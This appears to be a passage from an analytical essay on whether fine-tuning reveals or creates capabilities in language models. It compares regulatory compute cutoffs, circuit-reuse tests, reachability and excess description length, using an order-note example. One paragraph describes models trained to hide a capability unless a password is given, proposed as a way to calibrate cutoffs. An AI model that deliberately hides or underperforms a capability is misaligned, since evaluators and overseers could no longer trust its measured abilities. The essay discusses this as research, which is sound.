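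A cutoff is easy to apply, and an outsider can check it from training records without access to the weights. It is also hard to dispute, because two auditors with the same records will agree on whether a run used more than 10,000 examples. By contrast, the two circuit-finding methods that Li and Subramani compared produced component circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23.

European regulators already use a compute cutoff. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Above that threshold, the law firm Freshfields explains, regulators assume the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that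 cannot find out or estimate the original compute can still apply the rule, using a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission still expects to assess cases individually.

However, this rule determines who has to document a modified model, and it would be a poor test of revealing. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, so identical runs at two companies can have different legal results. A third of 10²⁵ FLOP is also about 33 times the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. A company could therefore use enough compute to train thirty small general-purpose models from scratch and still stay under the limit. The legal blog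 Technology's Legal Edge also describes institutions that quickly changed what an open-weights model could do by fine-tuning it on a dataset that was not particularly large.

A lower cutoff would be less generous but just as arbitrary, because how much training a capability needs depends on how the training is done. Luo and colleagues found that at a tenth of the learning rate, a model takes ten times as many steps to change its behaviour. A limit on steps would therefore classify two runs differently even if they differed only in learning rate. A limit of 10% of pretraining compute would also allow a thousand times as much fine-tuning compute for a model that took a thousand times as much to pretrain, though the larger model may well need fewer examples.

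Data quality can matter more than quantity. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "A simple addition problem" are both correct responses. A single training example may be enough to show the model which kind of response to give. But ten thousand order notes contain no information about Friday if they all say "Tuesday".

Counting trained parameters instead of examples doesn't give a natural cutoff either. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The results fit a logistic curve, which is a smooth S shape, so there is no jump where a cutoff could go.

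### Little or much training, old or new mechanism

If the amount of training reliably indicated the mechanism, a little fine-tuning would always reuse an existing mechanism and a lot would always build a new one. The circuit studies only partly test this.

| | An old mechanism does the work | A new mechanism does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Little training | Base Llama follows hints in chat format after about 200 examples | No good case |
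| Much training | Tulu follows hints in chat format after 939,000 examples | Stored facts about invented people; no good case for a procedure |

The two hint-following models come from the study by Gupta and colleagues. Patching the same eight heads reversed more than half of the switches in the models trained on about 200 assistant examples, and 37% to 58% in models trained on 200 examples of code. The evidence for Tulu is less direct. Restoring the base weights in six heads hardly changed its behaviour, and its reader heads attended to the suggested letter more than the base model's did, as in the small runs. Training on 200 examples and training on 939,000 probably activate the same heads.

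A cutoff between those numbers would imply that the small run revealed the behaviour and the large run conferred it, which seems wrong. But a defender of cutoffs can reply that the limit should apply to the least training that would have been enough, not the amount a developer happened to use. Two hundred examples were enough, so both runs would count as revealing the behaviour. A counterexample to this version of the cutoff would be a mechanism that existed before fine-tuning but that no small run can bring into use, and none of the circuit studies has established one.

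This is a good reply, but it gives up much of what made cutoffs attractive. Training records show how much data a developer used, which may be far more than the minimum. One successful small run proves that a small run is enough, but failed runs can't rule out that another small run would work. If the engineer needs 50,000 notes, somebody with better notes might need 50. A cutoff on the minimum can therefore support the conclusion that fine-tuning revealed an ability, but the conclusion that it conferred one is always provisional.

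The cell for little training and a new mechanism is empty. A case there would also be important, because it would show that a new mechanism can form below a low cutoff and be wrongly counted as reuse. Teaching a model an invented fact is the obvious candidate, since a few repetitions may be enough, but Ou and colleagues traced circuits only during training on many facts. The lack of a case is weak evidence that low cutoffs avoid this error, because most circuit studies began with tasks the base model could already partly do.

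### Thresholds inside the circuit methods

The mechanistic criterion would have a clear advantage if it did without thresholds. The studies behind it contain plenty of them.

| Study | Threshold | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The top 5% of edges form the circuit | Which connections seem to have changed |
| Prakash and colleagues | A head that contributes less than 1% leaves the circuit | How many heads the two models share |
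| Oh and Demberg | A circuit keeps at least 85% of the model's accuracy | Whether the circuit is adequate |
| Minder and colleagues | A feature with a ν above 0.6 is not new | How many new features fine-tuning added |
| Gupta and colleagues | A swap that moves less than 30% of the difference has no effect | Which layers carry the change |
| Jain and colleagues | Fine-tuning data must be far smaller than pretraining data | Whether their definition applies at all |

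Some of these thresholds matter less than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues also studied cases where a model retracts a correct answer after a user challenges it. They decided in advance to count the hint-following heads as involved only if patching them reversed at least half of the retractions. Patching reversed 75% in a small Gemma model and 44% in Llama, so Llama fell below the threshold. But patching random heads reversed at most 3%, so the results are good evidence that the hint-following heads contribute in both models.

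The condition on data in Jain and colleagues' definition is more awkward, because it puts a quantitative cutoff inside a mechanistic account. The cutoff is reasonable, since fine-tuning on as much data as was used in pretraining could rebuild the whole model, leaving the old weights as little more than a starting point. The conditions of presence, continuity and dependence can do without this limit, because a rebuilt mechanism would fail the test for continuity. But we then need to decide how much the model's behavior must still depend on the old weights to count as reuse. A reuse score of 0.8 suggests that fine-tuning revealed an existing capability and 0.1 suggests that it conferred a new one, but a score of 0.5 could be classified either way.

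The criterion still needs a threshold, but on the amount of reuse instead of the amount of training. This is an improvement because our question is about reuse, and because the engineer can check how much her result depends on her choices. If she traces the circuit with the top 1%, 5% and 10% of edges and reuse stays near 0.8, the percentage she chooses hardly matters. She has no similar way to check whether the limit on order notes should have been 1,000 or 10,000.

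### Reweighting what the model could already do

Li and Liu avoid circuits altogether. They describe fine-tuning as a compromise between producing the wanted answers and staying close to the base model. In their account, the ideal fine-tuned distribution q minimizes a quantity with the same form as free energy in physics:

F(q) = average of E(x, y) over answers y drawn from q + β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

E is low for wanted answers, p₀ is the base model, and the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from it. In RL, E is the reward with its sign reversed. For SFT, they work backwards to the E that would make the example answers the best solution:

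E(x, y) = −β · log[p_demo(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

where p_demo is the distribution of the examples. An answer that is more common in the examples than in the base model's output therefore has low energy. If the base model gives a required answer zero probability, the ratio is infinite and reweighting can no longer describe what training has to do. Li and Liu place the boundary between eliciting and creating a capability there in principle, and in practice at the edge of accessible support, which is what a model can reach on a finite budget.

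In RL with a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy is the base model's distribution reweighted by reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If the base model answers correctly one time in a thousand, and a right answer earns one more point of reward than a wrong one, right answers become more common than wrong ones once β falls below about 0.145. A gradual change in β can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability.

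Li and Liu distinguish behaviours that the base model produces regularly from those that appear only over many attempts, and count making either kind more reliable as elicitation. Other behaviours lie behind a barrier because the model must follow an unlikely path through many steps to produce them. Training that crosses this barrier, for instance by searching over partial solutions, counts as creation. If the base model gives a behaviour no probability, training needs new information from outside.

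The result depends on how many attempts the budget allows. If the base model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to in 10,000. The same fine-tuning would then count as creation with 100 attempts and elicitation with 10,000. Li and Liu accept this, and say that reachability is relative to the decoding method, the way of scoring answers and the compute budget. Their position paper contains no experiments and no standard way to measure what is reachable.

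Their account could disagree with the mechanistic criterion in either direction. Suppose other components mask the shop's next-day block so completely that the base model never names the right day within budget. Fine-tuning would count as creating the capability on their account, but as revealing it on the mechanistic criterion.

The opposite can happen on tasks with few possible answers. Suppose the base model names one of the seven weekdays at random. It will name the right one within a few tries on any order note, so fine-tuning only reweights answers it could already reach. But computing the reward R(x, y) requires knowing the right day for each training note. On a new note, the fine-tuned model gets no reward and must work out the day itself, perhaps with a block that training built from nothing. The formula describes the distribution that training aims for but not the computation that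 produces it. Li and Liu could reply that the relevant behaviour is naming the right day consistently, but then a single success no longer shows that the base model could already do it.

Li and Liu's classification can differ from what a circuit analysis finds when solutions are long. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole proof in fewer than one in a trillion attempts. With a checker that tests each step and lets the model retry, it needs about 80 single-step attempts. Li and Liu would count training on proofs found this way as creation, because the checker made the path reachable. Tracing each step might show that its circuit was already in the base model and that training had only made it more reliable.

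### Measuring how many bits training adds

Excess description length (EDL), the measure from Donoway and colleagues, instead counts the bits that a model absorbs from its training labels. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of the base model and the same order notes, but only Alice has the answers. She sends him the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, and after each one they both train their copies on it. The better the model predicts an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. At the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice. EDL is the length of her message minus the bits that the fine-tuned model would need to encode the same number of new answers. With random labels there is nothing general to learn, so EDL stays near zero however long training continues.

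A single EDL total is hard to interpret, so Donoway and colleagues also look at how EDL per example changes with dataset size. EDL per example falls steadily when fine-tuning elicits a capability, because the first few examples produce nearly all of the improvement. It may rise at first when fine-tuning teaches a new capability, because the model cannot generalize until it has seen enough of the capability's parts.

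Both patterns show up in an idealized version of the shop. Suppose the model's loss starts at 2.8 bits per label, as before, and falls to 0.1 bits on any weekday it can handle. If the model already has a next-day block and only needs to learn when to use it, one note is enough for all seven days, but if it has to build a lookup table, it needs one note for each day.

| Notes in the training set | EDL per note, old block | EDL per note, new table |
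|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 bits | 0.4 bits |
| 5 | 0.5 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 10 | 0.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 20 | 0.1 bits | 0.8 bits |
| 200 | 0.01 bits | 0.1 bits |

The measure separates the two cases well here, even though the table takes only about 19 bits. A real run is unlikely to separate them as clearly. If the model also has to learn an answer format, EDL per note can fall early even when fine-tuning is teaching something new, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

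Some experimental evidence supports the link to prior ability. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes just a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues also tested the effect of first teaching models a skill such as multiplication. A later task that had shown the pattern for teaching then showed the pattern for elicitation, and the information involved fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This test is useful because the researchers changed the model's prior ability instead of guessing at it.

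Even so, EDL doesn't always show whether training reused a circuit. Suppose the old next-day block works for every weekday, but training has to connect it to order notes one weekday at a time. The curve would then be the same as if the model had learned a new table. EDL also depends on the learning rate. If a lower rate delays the drop in loss from 10 notes to 100, the total rises from about 27 bits to 270, even though the mechanism may be identical. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful because some procedures extract information less efficiently. They advise holding the procedure fixed in comparisons.

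EDL can also miss a shortcut, because its test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Jain and colleagues' model learned to add one to the number of a's, a shortcut that would have predicted such test strings very well. EDL would therefore have been small, making it seem that the model could already count b's before fine-tuning.

This approach has thresholds too. LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning once it has to store more than a certain number of bits per trained parameter. Donoway and colleagues put that point at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching, and say that the theoretical basis for these values is an open question. A task at 0.5 bits would fall between the two ranges.

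### What each test requires

| Test | What the tester needs | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on data or compute | Training records | They show the training used, not the training needed |
| Reachable behaviour | Many samples from the base model and a way to score them | Rare successes and long tasks make sampling expensive |
| Excess description length | Losses from the first pass through the data, and the final loss on new data | So far it covers only supervised fine-tuning |
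| Circuits | The weights of both models and a traced circuit | Researchers have traced circuits mainly for short answers |

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private, so an outside auditor could rarely run the circuit tests. Scale is another obstacle. Gupta and colleagues measured behaviour in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but analysed circuits only in models of up to 14 billion. Even in small models, the attention heads they identified explained much less when the model answered in its own words.

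The criterion is even harder to apply to long, open-ended tasks. The circuits in the studies of boxes, names, hints and arithmetic produce a single word, letter or number. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning revealed an ability to find and exploit a flaw in a large program has no comparable circuit to restore or ablate. She could test individual steps, such as recognizing an unsafe line of code, but training may instead have added the ability to choose and combine hundreds of them. The limit on EDL also applies here, because developers often use RL to train models for long tasks.

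### Replacing cutoffs, calibrating them, or dropping the distinction

The best argument for replacing cutoffs is that the criterion can help predict how a model will handle inputs that nobody has tested. If the model still uses the old next-day block, and the engineer has checked that the block handles every weekday, she has good reason to expect the right answer on new kinds of order notes. Knowing that she trained on 200 notes gives her no such reason, because the model might have learned a shortcut. However, a regulator needs some answer for every model, and the criterion can't provide one where nobody has found a circuit. It can therefore justify overriding a cutoff in a well-studied case, but it can't yet replace cutoffs altogether.

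Circuits could instead help to choose the cutoff, using models whose abilities are known in advance. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. A researcher could fine-tune such models without the password, alongside similar models that never had the capability, and compare how much training each group needs. If the first group needed at most 300 examples and the second at least 5,000, a cutoff of 1,000 would separate them. The researcher would also have to check that the first group reused its existing circuits, because a model that relearned the skill from scratch would not show how much training it takes to reveal a hidden one.

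The resulting cutoff would be less arbitrary, but it would hold only for similar models, tasks and training settings. A capability hidden behind a password may also be easier to recover than one that pretraining left incomplete or unconnected. And regulators most need a cutoff for the longest tasks, where researchers would find it hardest to check the circuits.

The remaining option is for developers to report the examples, compute or bits needed to reach a given level of performance, instead of asking whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred the capability. Where possible, they would also report how much of each step the base model's machinery carries out. This removes the trivialization objection without a cutoff. A network with random weights can learn to write sonnets with about as much training as a base model's pretraining, while a base model needs very little further training. Developers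 can report both amounts without deciding where between them a capability begins.

For many decisions, it is enough to know how much data or compute the fine-tuning takes. A company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know how little of either somebody would need to make the model dangerous, whether or not the fine-tuning reuses existing circuits. The amount alone is less helpful to a developer who removed dangerous material from the pretraining data and finds that a small amount of fine-tuning brings the capability back. She needs to know whether the filter left the mechanism in place or the model can learn it quickly, because better filtering would be the obvious remedy only in the first case. A single yes or no would probably be too crude for her as well, since the filter may have removed some steps of the mechanism and left others.
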